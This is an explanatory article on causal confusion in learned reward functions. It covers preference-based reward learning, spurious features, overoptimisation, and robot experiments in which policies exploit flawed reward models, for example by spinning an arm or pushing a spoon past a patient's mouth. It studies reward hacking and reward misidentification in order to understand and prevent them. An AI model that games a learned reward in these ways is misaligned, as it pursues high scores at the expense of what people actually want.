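# Causal confusion in learned reward functions and the effect of model capacity

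## Learning a reward from comparisons

Causal confusion in a learned reward function is a fault in how some AI systems acquire their goals. Developers often train a network to predict which of two behaviours a person would prefer, then train a second system to earn high scores from that network. The network may come to depend on features that merely accompanied what people liked in the training data. Ordinary tests miss this because the network still predicts people's choices well on similar data. The problem appears once the second system has trained on the scores. Researchers disagree about whether a larger network makes causal confusion more likely.

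In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward. This works best where someone can write the reward down, as with the score of a video game, but for many tasks that is hard to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but they struggle to demonstrate movement for a body with many joints and a nonhuman shape. A person also can't score every action, because training may take thousands of hours of experience.

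To reduce the effort required of people, one study had contractors watch two clips, each one or two seconds long, and say which was better. Each comparison took three to five seconds. A network learned to predict these answers, and its output served as the reward. People gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system performed nearly as well with 700 comparisons as it did with the real reward. With 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of work, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate.

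### The procedure

The *true reward* is the function that expresses what the person wants. In ordinary use, nobody can write this function down. Experimenters therefore pick tasks where they can, hide the function from the learner, and use it afterwards to measure how well the learner did.

The first step is to collect *preference pairs*. A pair consists of two trajectories (sequences of observations and actions), or two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking which one a person preferred. In many experiments, a program labels the pairs using the true reward instead, which removes human error and makes it easy to produce thousands of labels.

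The second step is to fit the *reward model*, a network that scores a behaviour or an answer. Training adjusts it until the preferred item in each pair tends to get the higher score.

In the third step a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score. For language models the usual objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy's answers drift from those of the model it started as. Liu and colleagues give the reason: without the penalty the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. (Newer one-stage methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy on the pairs directly and drop the separate reward model.)

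The steps can run once or in a loop, and the choice matters a good deal. Christiano and colleagues ran all three at the same time, so people kept judging the policy's latest behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) mostly ran the steps once, which is simpler, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the first systematic study of causal confusion in reward models. In that setup, they fitted one reward model to a fixed set of pairs, then ran a million steps of reinforcement learning with no further human feedback.

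### From labels to scores

To turn labels into scores one needs an assumption about how a person's choice depends on reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two items, the probability that the person prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(B) − r(A)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Put another way, the log-odds of preferring B equal the difference in reward. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. For a trajectory, r is the sum of the rewards at each step, so a single label has to account for everything that happened in the clip.

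Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 2.5. The difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability that the person prefers B is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. If the label says B, this pair adds −ln(0.82), about 0.20, to the training loss. If the label says A, the model had given that outcome a probability of only 0.18, and the pair adds 1.70. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the whole set of labels most probable, which means maximising the likelihood

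L(θ) = product over all pairs of σ(r_θ(preferred item) − r_θ(other item)).

In practice, training minimises the negative logarithm of L, which is the sum of the losses just computed. To account for careless raters, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap in reward.

This likelihood depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both in the example changes nothing. The data therefore determine rewards only relative to one another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that, for language models, one can add a different amount for every prompt without altering the fit. The labels also record only which item won, not why, so any change to the network that raises the winner's score relative to the loser's lowers the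 loss, whatever feature of the winner the network uses.

### Features, distributions and capacity

A feature is a property of a state or an answer that can affect the score, such as the distance from a robot's hand to its target, the speed of a joint, or the number of words. A *causal feature* is one that the true reward depends on. A *spurious feature* predicts the labels in the training data, but the true reward does not depend on it. Some papers call it a distractor or a nuisance variable. Causal confusion occurs when a learned model relies on spurious features instead of, or in addition to, causal ones.

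*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives a small example. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal cell while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In trajectories where the agent walks straight to the goal and halts, still water is a strong sign of success. A reward model that relies on the water will rank those trajectories correctly, but it will also give a high score to an agent that stands still anywhere on the grid.

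Kobalczyk and van der Schaar frame causality as a question about intervention: would a person's preference change if one characteristic of an answer, such as its conciseness, were changed and the rest stayed the same? Comparisons collected without controlling which features vary may not be enough to answer this, because when two features always occur together, the data can't be used to separate their effects.

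The *reward-learning distribution* consists of the states or answers on which the reward model trained, and held-out test pairs normally come from it too. The *policy distribution* consists of the states or answers that the policy produces while it optimises against the reward model, and these may not resemble the training data. Christiano and colleagues saw the effect of this mismatch when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and on the game Pong the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, so the same rally went on and on. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

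Researchers often compare two reward functions using the EPIC distance, a number from 0 to 1 that ignores differences that cannot change the best policy. The distance depends on the distribution used for the comparison, so a reward model can be close to the true reward on the reward-learning distribution but far from it on the policy distribution.

*Capacity* is the range of functions a model can represent. Experimenters vary it by changing the number of layers, their width or the total number of parameters. Suppose people prefer summaries of medium length. A reward model that multiplies length by a fixed weight can only favour longer answers or shorter ones. A network with one or two hidden layers can represent a peak at medium length, and one with still more capacity can represent a different peak for each type of task. More capacity lets a model express the true reward more exactly, but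 it also lets the model express many wrong rewards that fit the same labels.

### Where the idea came from

The term "causal confusion" comes from imitation learning, where a network copies an expert's actions and no reward is involved. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate it with a thought experiment about two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives properly on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. That rule almost never fails in the recordings. When the network itself is driving, however, the light comes on only after it brakes, so the network has no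 signal to start braking.

De Haan and colleagues also ran experiments on standard control tasks (MountainCar, the Hopper robot and three Atari games). They added the expert's previous action to the imitator's input, as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the screen, and kept the architecture and demonstrations the same. All the imitators reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the imitator with the extra digit had a lower validation loss but scored worse in play. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe the general pattern of low loss on recorded data but poor performance once the policy's own actions determine its next inputs.

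In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), one referee wondered whether the effect was an artefact of adding the previous action to the input, in which case the lesson was simply not to append past actions. The paper's best evidence against this comes from Wang and colleagues, who had trained driving policies in a realistic video game with and without the car's recent path as an input. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse, with about 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The spread around those collision counts is wide, and Wang's team had not set out to test causes, so the results show the symptom in a more natural setting but don't prove the mechanism. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later treated reliance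 on the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion.

De Haan and colleagues proposed using interventions to identify which inputs matter. For example, switching the brake light on and off and watching what the expert does would quickly show that the light does not matter. Their method trains one network that can run on any subset of the inputs, then finds the right subset by trying policies in the environment or by asking the expert about states where the candidate policies disagree.

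The claim that more information can hurt is different from the claim that bigger models are worse. The imitation experiments increased the input. A reward model's input can be increased in the same way, for example by adding joint speeds to distances, without changing its layers. Enlarging the reward model while keeping its inputs fixed is a change in capacity, which the 2019 results do not test. A third change is to enlarge the policy while keeping the reward model fixed, which may make the policy better at finding whatever the reward model overrates. These changes are not perfectly separate, since every new input adds a few weights, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. Tien and colleagues say that findings about more capable agents inspired their experiments on the capacity of reward models, so researchers have been moving from one kind of change to another since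 early in the subject's history.

### Neighbouring failures

Tien and colleagues use *reward misidentification* to mean that a reward model has low test error but a policy that optimises it performs poorly on the true reward. Causal confusion is one cause. A reward model may also use only causal features but combine them wrongly, or it may lack access to something the person cared about. In their robot experiments, one of the worst errors involved a feature that did matter to the true reward, so removing the spurious inputs would not have fixed it.

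Reward hacking is an older and looser term. In the classic case, a programmer writes a reward formula by hand and leaves something out, and the agent exploits the omission. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this case in 2022 with proxy rewards they designed themselves. One can read such a formula to look for the mistake, whereas the mistake in a learned reward comes from the data and is somewhere in the network's weights. Many authors call both cases hacking, and the policy's behaviour can look identical in both.

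Causal confusion in a learned reward is harder to distinguish from *goal misgeneralisation*, which also involves spurious correlations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the game CoinRun, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The policy learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct throughout.

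Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training can distinguish goal misgeneralization from a misidentified reward. An agent that runs past the coin gets no reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to follow an expert through a series of coloured spheres. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and received negative reward throughout. A misidentified reward model, by contrast, gives the bad behaviour a high score. Tien and colleagues checked that the reward model scored the failed policy above one trained on the true reward, which rules out poor reinforcement learning as the explanation for the failure.

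The two failures are similar. The reward model in the water-glass example generalised wrongly from correct labels, much as the CoinRun agent did from correct rewards. The failures differ in which component went wrong, and one system can have both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about goals in general, noting that developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalise badly from it.

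## How a spurious feature enters the reward and why optimisation magnifies it

### The causal graph

A person prefers one behaviour to another because of some of its features, and training has to infer those features from labels that record the preferences. Tien and colleagues draw this process as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first would change the second. Each state has causal features x and spurious features z. Arrows run from x to the true reward, and from the true rewards of the two trajectories being compared to the label, but no arrow runs from z to the true reward. The label also has an arrow from η, which stands for the labeller's noise and bias. A second version of the graph adds features u that affect the true reward but are missing from the reward model's input, such as whether the food is still on a spoon.

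The features x and z may be correlated even though neither causes the other. They may share a cause, or the way trajectories are collected may make them vary together, as it did with still water and success in the water-glass example.

The reward model takes both x and z as input, and training can connect either one to the score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, draw this part of the graph for language models. A prompt and its answer contain causal factors, such as the quality of a mathematical solution, and non-causal ones, such as length. Both can affect the predicted reward, and the path from the non-causal factors leads to reward hacking. A robust reward model should satisfy *causal invariance*, which Yang and colleagues write as statistical independence between the predicted reward and the non-causal factors.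 Taken literally, this condition is too strict, because if good solutions tend to be long, even the true reward is correlated with length. Their example suggests a better condition, which is that lengthening an answer without improving the solution should leave its score unchanged.

In this graph, the learned reward can go wrong by using z, using x in the wrong form, lacking u, or fitting labels that η has distorted.

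### Two features that move together

Suppose the true reward is x, the learned reward is a·x + b·z, and z equals x in every training state. The predicted probability that B beats A is then

σ(a(x_B − x_A) + b(z_B − z_A)) = σ((a + b)(x_B − x_A)).

The two weights appear only as a sum, so the labels can determine a + b but not a and b individually. For each training or held-out pair from the same source, the weights (1, 0), (0.95, 0.05) and (0, 1) give the same probability, so ten times as much of this data would not separate them.

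Different pairs of weights fit the data equally well, so the training procedure determines which pair is learned. In this linear case, z equals x, so the gradient is the same for both weights, and gradient descent from (0, 0) raises them together until they reach (0.5, 0.5). A penalty on the squares of the weights also favours an even split. In a deeper network, the result is harder to predict, and capacity may affect it.

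If a policy reaches a state that never occurred in training, with x = 0 and z = 100, a person would regard that state as worthless.

| Weights (a, b) | Score of the good behaviour, x = z = 3 | Score of the worthless state, x = 0, z = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 3 | 5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 50 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 100 |

The second model puts 95% of its weight on the right feature and still scores the worthless state higher, by 5 to 3. A small weight on the spurious feature is enough to cause this if that feature has a wide range. With b = 0.05, any z above 60 scores higher than the good behaviour, and with b = 0.01 the threshold is 300. The speed of a robot's joint is one such feature, because a robot that learns to spin can move much faster than anything in its training data.

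Real features seldom match exactly, so suppose instead that z and x put 95% of pairs in the same order. A model that uses only z is then 95% accurate on noiseless labels, although it ignores the only feature that matters. The other 5% of pairs contain evidence against it, and with enough of them the likelihood will be higher for the model that uses x. Random mistakes by the labeller weaken this evidence a little. If 10% of labels are wrong, the model that uses x is 90% accurate and the model that uses z is 86% accurate, so the gap shrinks from five points to four. A closer correlation weakens the evidence much more, because if the features agree on 99% of pairs, only ten pairs in a thousand distinguish the two models.

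Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how correlation between two features affects reward models trained on text. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. The reward models were trained only on the texts and the resulting labels. As the correlation between the two scores in the training set rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar held-out pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the correlation was negative fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

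Both features are causal in that experiment, so the models' mistake was to weight them wrongly. The reversed pairs were also harder, by almost five points even for the model trained on uncorrelated data, probably because the two scores partly cancel out and leave smaller differences in reward. Correlation explains only the further drop of about five points. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 across the whole of UltraFeedback, so the effect isn't confined to artificial extremes.

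More data of the same kind may do little to help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) compared reward models trained on 200 to 2,000 comparisons, and its baseline methods improved only marginally before plateauing. The paper attributes this to the extra samples reinforcing the models' reliance on spurious features. The algebra predicts this result when the correlation is exact. When it is imperfect, enough data should eventually correct the error, but the amount needed may be very large.

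### A causal feature in the wrong form

The second example has no spurious feature. Let d be the position of a spoon relative to a person's mouth, negative in front of the mouth, zero at it and positive beyond it. The true reward is −|d|, which is highest at d = 0. Suppose the spoon approaches from the front in every training trajectory, so d is always negative. Then −|d| equals d, so the rule "reward = d" gives every training state its true reward.

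The two functions disagree once the spoon passes the mouth. At d = 0.2 the true reward is −0.2, but the learned rule gives +0.2, more than the 0 it gives to a spoon at the mouth. A policy that optimises the rule will improve on both measures until the spoon reaches the mouth. It will then keep going, and each further step will raise the learned score by as much as it lowers the true reward. Tien and colleagues found this kind of error in a simulated feeding robot, which moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head.

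Comparisons that include overshooting can correct the rule only if the overshooting trajectory loses. For example, a spoon at 0.2 is worse than one at −0.1, so a correct label for that pair contradicts the rule. Comparing 0.2 with −0.5 doesn't correct the rule, because 0.2 is better and the rule already ranks it higher.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats the same problem in general terms. It considers agents whose training ensures that they care about every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which the agent's value function can still be catastrophic. In one example, defined on the interval from 0 to 1, the proxy is highest where the human value function is lowest. As optimisation becomes stronger, the probability moves around at first and then collects entirely at the proxy's peak. The example proves that such proxies can exist, but it doesn't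 show how often training on comparisons produces one.

### Missing features and noisy labels

If the reward model lacks a causal feature, a spurious one can become useful. Suppose the true reward is x + u, the model observes x and z but not u, and z happens to equal u in the training data. The model's best prediction is then x + z. In the first example, x alone would have fitted just as well, so the weight on z was optional. Here, removing z would lower test accuracy, so a developer who selects models by test accuracy will keep z. More data from the same source would only support that choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as omitted-variable bias, in which a variable gets credit for the effect of one that was left out.

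Even without a stand-in like z, optimising a reward that leaves something out can do great harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an agent that divides limited resources among several attributes of the world, but whose proxy reward includes only some of them. If the proxy always increases with the attributes it includes, and the optimisation converges, then every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If that minimum is low enough, people's utility falls below any given level. The result depends on a trade-off between attributes, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by reducing the omitted ones. Such a trade-off is realistic in many tasks. For example, a robot can often move a spoon to the mouth faster if it doesn't have to keep the food on it.

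The effect of label noise depends on what the noise correlates with. Independent mistakes weaken the evidence, as in the 90% and 86% above. Systematic mistakes are worse because they add an arrow to the causal graph, from a spurious feature to the label. If tired labellers choose the longer answer whenever they can't judge which is better, then length causes some of the labels. A model that fits those labels perfectly will reward length, and the problem can't be detected from the labels alone. One of the simulated labellers in Tien and colleagues' study is systematically short-sighted. It discounts rewards by 1% for every step before the end of the trajectory, so a reward 100 steps before the end counts for 37% of its value.

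Noisy labels can also mislead the reward model when data are thin. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case in which people compare one pair of actions many times and another pair only once. That single label favours the worse action with a probability of about 0.27. The policy that follows the maximum-likelihood reward therefore has an expected loss above 0.1, however many times people compare the first pair. In the same example, a pessimistic version of the method marks down actions that the data barely cover, and its loss shrinks towards zero.

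### Why optimisation magnifies the error

A small or rare error in the reward model does little harm on the training distribution. But a policy searches for high scores rather than sampling that distribution at random, and states that the reward model overrates are more common among high-scoring states than among states in general. With the weights (0.95, 0.05), one more unit of x raises the score 19 times as much as one more unit of z. If the policy can raise z more than 19 times as easily as x, raising z is the better strategy, and a good optimiser will find it.

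The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-n, which draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) presents two known results about it. The chosen answer scores higher than a fresh one with probability n/(n + 1), which is 90% for n = 9 and 99% for n = 99. But a lower bound on the *regret*, the true reward lost relative to a better policy, grows in proportion to the reward model's error times the square root of n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from 4 samples to 100 multiplies that term by five. The win rate still rises because the same flawed model both selects the answer and scores it.

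Some errors matter much more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that reward hacking, the familiar kind of harm, can occur if a bad output scores higher than the output that is truly best. With weights of (0.95, 0.05), the state x = 0, z = 100 meets this condition, but x = 0, z = 40 does not, since it scores only 2 against 3 for the good behaviour. The second state may still do harm if it scores above the policy's current average. If that average is 1, for example, training may draw the policy towards this worthless state and keep it there for a long time. An error on an output that scores below the current average meets neither condition. Test accuracy weights all these errors equally, which is one reason it predicts so little about the policy.

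### What the labels can determine

Liu and colleagues ask what is still guaranteed once a policy optimises a reward model that fits the preference data well. The answer depends partly on which reward functions the data do not rule out and partly on how much damage the remaining error can do.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much an infinite supply of comparisons would reveal about the true reward. They assume a finite environment and labels whose noise follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If people compare all possible fragments of behaviour, the labels determine the reward of every transition except those that cannot occur. If people compare only whole trajectories from the starting states, the learned reward can differ from the true one in two ways. It can assign any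 value to transitions the agent can never reach, and it can differ by *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. Neither difference changes which policy is best in that environment.

These results are consistent with the worked examples because the theorems require comparisons of everything that can happen in the environment, including the state x = 0, z = 100. A dataset in which z always equals x omits that state, even though the policy can reach it. With full coverage, infinite data and the right model of noise, training would remove any reliance on a spurious feature.

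The noise is useful here because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of each choice shows the size of the gap in reward. Noiseless labels show only which option has the higher reward. In the first example, they would show that a + b is positive but not that it equals 1. Skalse and colleagues note that knowing the order of rewards isn't enough to find the best policy when actions have random outcomes, because the policy then has to weigh a small but certain gain against a large but unlikely one. The noise helps in this way only when every pair has many labels. Most datasets have one label per pair, and in the robot experiments noisy labels made policies worse.

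The guarantees weaken when the environment changes. Transitions that were impossible in training may become possible, and the comparisons do not constrain their reward at all. For rewards learned from expert policies, Skalse and colleagues prove the stronger result that the learned reward for an action can have any expected value and still fit the data wherever the new environment responds differently to that action. When two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit equally well.

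Kobalczyk and van der Schaar come to the same dividing line from the theory of causal inference. They want to predict which of any two answers a person would prefer, including answers the person never saw. Observed labels are enough for this under three assumptions:

- *Consistency*: the label records the preference that the person has for the pair on the screen.
- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing unobserved affects both which texts a person sees and which ones they prefer.
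- *Positivity*: every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing.

No text dataset could come close to covering every combination of texts, so two weaker assumptions about features replace positivity. A set of latent features must capture everything in the text that affects the reward, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. The average label for one combination of features then predicts preferences for new texts with the same combination. The first worked example violates the second assumption, because x = 0 never appears with z = 100.

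Unconfoundedness can fail when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, may ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a similar problem with labellers who cared either about helpfulness or about harmlessness. When each group wrote only its own type of prompt, reward models did well on the pairings of objective and prompt type seen in training. When labellers judged responses to the other group's prompts, accuracy fell to just below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the models were given each labeller's objective. Unconfoundedness and the other assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so a dataset that violates one may still produce a good reward model, especially if it combines data from several settings.

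Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, asked when a learner could separate spurious features from the others by itself. Their first theorem assumes that the developer can measure a suspected spurious attribute, such as length, and that the latent features related to it vary enough as it changes. The learner can then recover all the information in the features that are independent of that attribute. However, the method treats every feature that depends statistically on the attribute as spurious, so if correct answers tend to be longer, it would set correctness aside too.

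Their second theorem doesn't require such a measurement, but it does require sufficiently varied labellers. Each labeller's reward must be a linear function of some subset of the latent features. Every labeller must care about all the genuine features, and no spurious feature may influence every labeller. The learner can then recover the genuine features because they are the ones all the labellers share. The condition on spurious features is necessary because the learner can't distinguish a shared bias from a shared value. For example, if confident prose sways every labeller, no amount of comparison data will show that confidence was not what they wanted.

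### From error to regret

The remaining problem is how much true reward a policy can lose when the learned reward is slightly wrong. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance and proved a bound for environments with finitely many states and actions:

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance between the true and learned rewards, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. K measures coverage and must be large enough that neither the best policy for the true reward nor the best policy for the learned one ever makes a transition with more than K times its probability in the distribution used to compute D.

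A small D can still allow high regret, mainly because K can be large. Suppose the true reward is always +1 or −1. Regret then can't exceed 2/(1 − γ) whatever the learned reward, so the theorem's bound is informative only when D is below 1/(8K). If the learned reward draws the policy into a region that makes up 0.1% of the distribution, and the policy stays there, K is at least 1,000 and D must be below 0.000125. In the first worked example, all the models have a distance of zero from the true reward on the training distribution, but those with any weight on z send the policy to a state with zero probability under that distribution. No finite K exists for those models, so the theorem gives no bound.

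Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances with a tighter link to regret. They measure regret as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies, and consider any switch to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly, which covers partial as well as complete optimisation. In a finite environment where every state is reachable, the worst such regret lies between two fixed multiples of the STARC distance, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. They also prove that EPIC gives no such upper bound, because Gleave and colleagues' bound scales with the size of the reward, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same total.

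In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in continuous environments are cruder. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by potential shaping. They estimated the distance at about 0.90, although the correct value was zero. Their estimate for the true reward with its sign reversed was 1.71. The two estimates were in the right order, which is enough to rank candidate rewards but not to certify that one is safe to optimise. Computing a STARC or EPIC distance to the true reward also requires knowing the true reward, so the method is limited to experiments that fix it in advance.

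## Robot experiments: accurate reward models, failed policies

Simulated robot tasks meet this requirement because the simulator already contains a formula for the true reward. In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues used such tasks to study how learned rewards fail. They presented a revised version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023.

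The study has three main tasks. In *Reacher*, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In *Feeding*, a robot carries pieces of food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In *Itch Scratching*, a robot must repeatedly scratch one spot on a person's arm. The true reward in Reacher is minus the distance from the tip to the target, minus the squared size of the torques. The other two tasks also penalise distance and large actions, and add terms for things such as food in the mouth or on the floor, successful scratches, and the force on the person.

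### From 324 trajectories to 52,326 pairs

To produce the data, Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then replaced its actions with random ones, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so the trajectories ranged from expert to entirely random. A program compared every pair of trajectories and labelled it using the true reward. The small dataset had 40 trajectories (780 pairs), the medium one had 120 (7,140 pairs), and the large one had 324 (52,326 pairs).

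There was less feedback than the last figure suggests. A ranking of the 324 trajectories determines all the error-free labels, and an ordinary sorting method would recover that ranking from fewer than 2,500 comparisons. The trajectories are also similar, since they all mix an expert's actions with random ones. In Reacher, for example, none shows the arm spinning very fast.

This way of making data also creates correlations. More random actions lower the true reward and change every feature that differs between expert and random movement. The level of randomness is therefore a common cause, so a feature can predict the labels even if the true reward ignores it.

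The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Tien and colleagues added inputs where necessary so that the true reward could in principle be computed from the network's inputs. They then trained a policy on the network's score for a million steps and a reference policy on the true reward for equally long. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

### Ruling out other explanations

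A policy can also do badly because the reward model failed to learn the labels, or because reinforcement learning failed to optimise the reward model's score. To rule these out, Tien and colleagues checked that the reward model predicted the labels of unseen pairs well and that it scored the failed policy above the reference policy.

With the large dataset, all three tasks met both conditions:

| Task | Test accuracy | Reward model's score (learned-reward policy / reference policy) | True reward (same order) | Success rate (same order) |
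|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 0.100 / 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 0.603 / 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 0.013 / 0.970 |

Tien and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,770 pairs built from 60 more trajectories, which they generated in the same way. If those trajectories were split evenly across the six levels of randomness, about 85% of the test pairs compared trajectories from different levels. Any feature that tracks the level of randomness would rank most of those pairs correctly, so 97% accuracy is easier to reach than it seems.

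Tien and colleagues describe the policies' performance as very low whatever the amount of data, which is fair for Reacher and Itch Scratching but less fair for Feeding. Success in Reacher rose from 4% with the small dataset to 10% with the large one, and in Itch Scratching it never passed 1.3%. More trajectories clearly helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then to 60.3%, although the average true reward stayed negative.

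Another experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently. The reward model trained on the large dataset was 94.3% accurate, but the policy trained with it earned an average true reward of −747, compared with 179 for the reference policy.

HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, followed the usual pattern only with the small dataset. The reward model scored its own policy at 1,608 and the reference policy at 1,101, although the reference policy earned about twice as much true reward. With the medium dataset the two scores were almost equal. With the large dataset the reward model scored the reference policy at 816 and its own policy at 191, yet the policy trained on that reward succeeded only 33% of the time. These scores suggest that the low success rate came from reinforcement learning failing to optimise a largely correct reward, rather than from a bad reward.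 Tien and colleagues attributed the better reward to the simplicity of the task, because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input.

### Which features caused the behaviour

Tien and colleagues examined the reward models using *gradient saliency*, following *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020). This method runs a trajectory through the reward network with the weights fixed and computes the derivative of the score with respect to each input. A positive derivative means that a small increase in that input would raise the score. They did this at every time step and also measured how widely each feature varied along the trajectory. The range matters as much as the derivative, as the earlier worked example showed.

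The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but it scored a folded arm that spun very fast above both. The derivative for the speed of each joint was only slightly positive, because the network had learned a weak correlation between high speed and high reward in the training data. But the policy spun so fast that these small derivatives added up to a large score. The map also showed mistakes about causal features. The score increased with the tip's offset from the target along one axis, and the model rewarded one of the two torques at nearly every step, although the true reward penalises both.

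In Feeding, the learned reward's derivative with respect to the spoon's offset from the mouth stayed positive throughout, so the spoon went past the mouth, as in the earlier example of −|d|. A correct reward's derivative would change sign at the mouth.

The Itch Scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tip near the itch. The saliency map had large positive values for two components of the offset from the target and for the actions that drive the last two joints. Tien and colleagues call the weight on these actions spurious, but they also list the actions as causal features, because the true reward penalises large actions. The reward model used a causal feature in the wrong form, as in Feeding. All three main failures show reward misidentification, but the evidence for causal confusion in the strict sense is mostly from Reacher, because only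 that failure comes mainly from a feature that the true reward ignores.

Saliency has limits as a diagnostic tool. A derivative describes only small changes around the states in one trajectory. An investigator who has already watched the arm spin will also naturally look for a weight on speed. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods may miss a problem and give engineers a false sense of security.

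### Removing the spurious features

A stronger test is to remove the suspected features and train again. Reacher has 13 inputs, and 8 of them are spurious: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the joint speeds, and the coordinates of the target. (The target's position matters only relative to the tip, and that relative position is a separate input.) When Tien and colleagues removed all eight, the policy improved greatly. When they left some in, performance fell almost in proportion to the number left. Because they changed the inputs but not the task, this is the study's best evidence that spurious features cause the failure in Reacher.

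Validation and test accuracy also rose slightly when the spurious features were removed. The training data must therefore have contained some evidence against these features that the network had not fully used. A developer comparing the two reward models on held-out pairs would have chosen the right one, but could not have told from the small difference in accuracy how much better the policy trained on it was.

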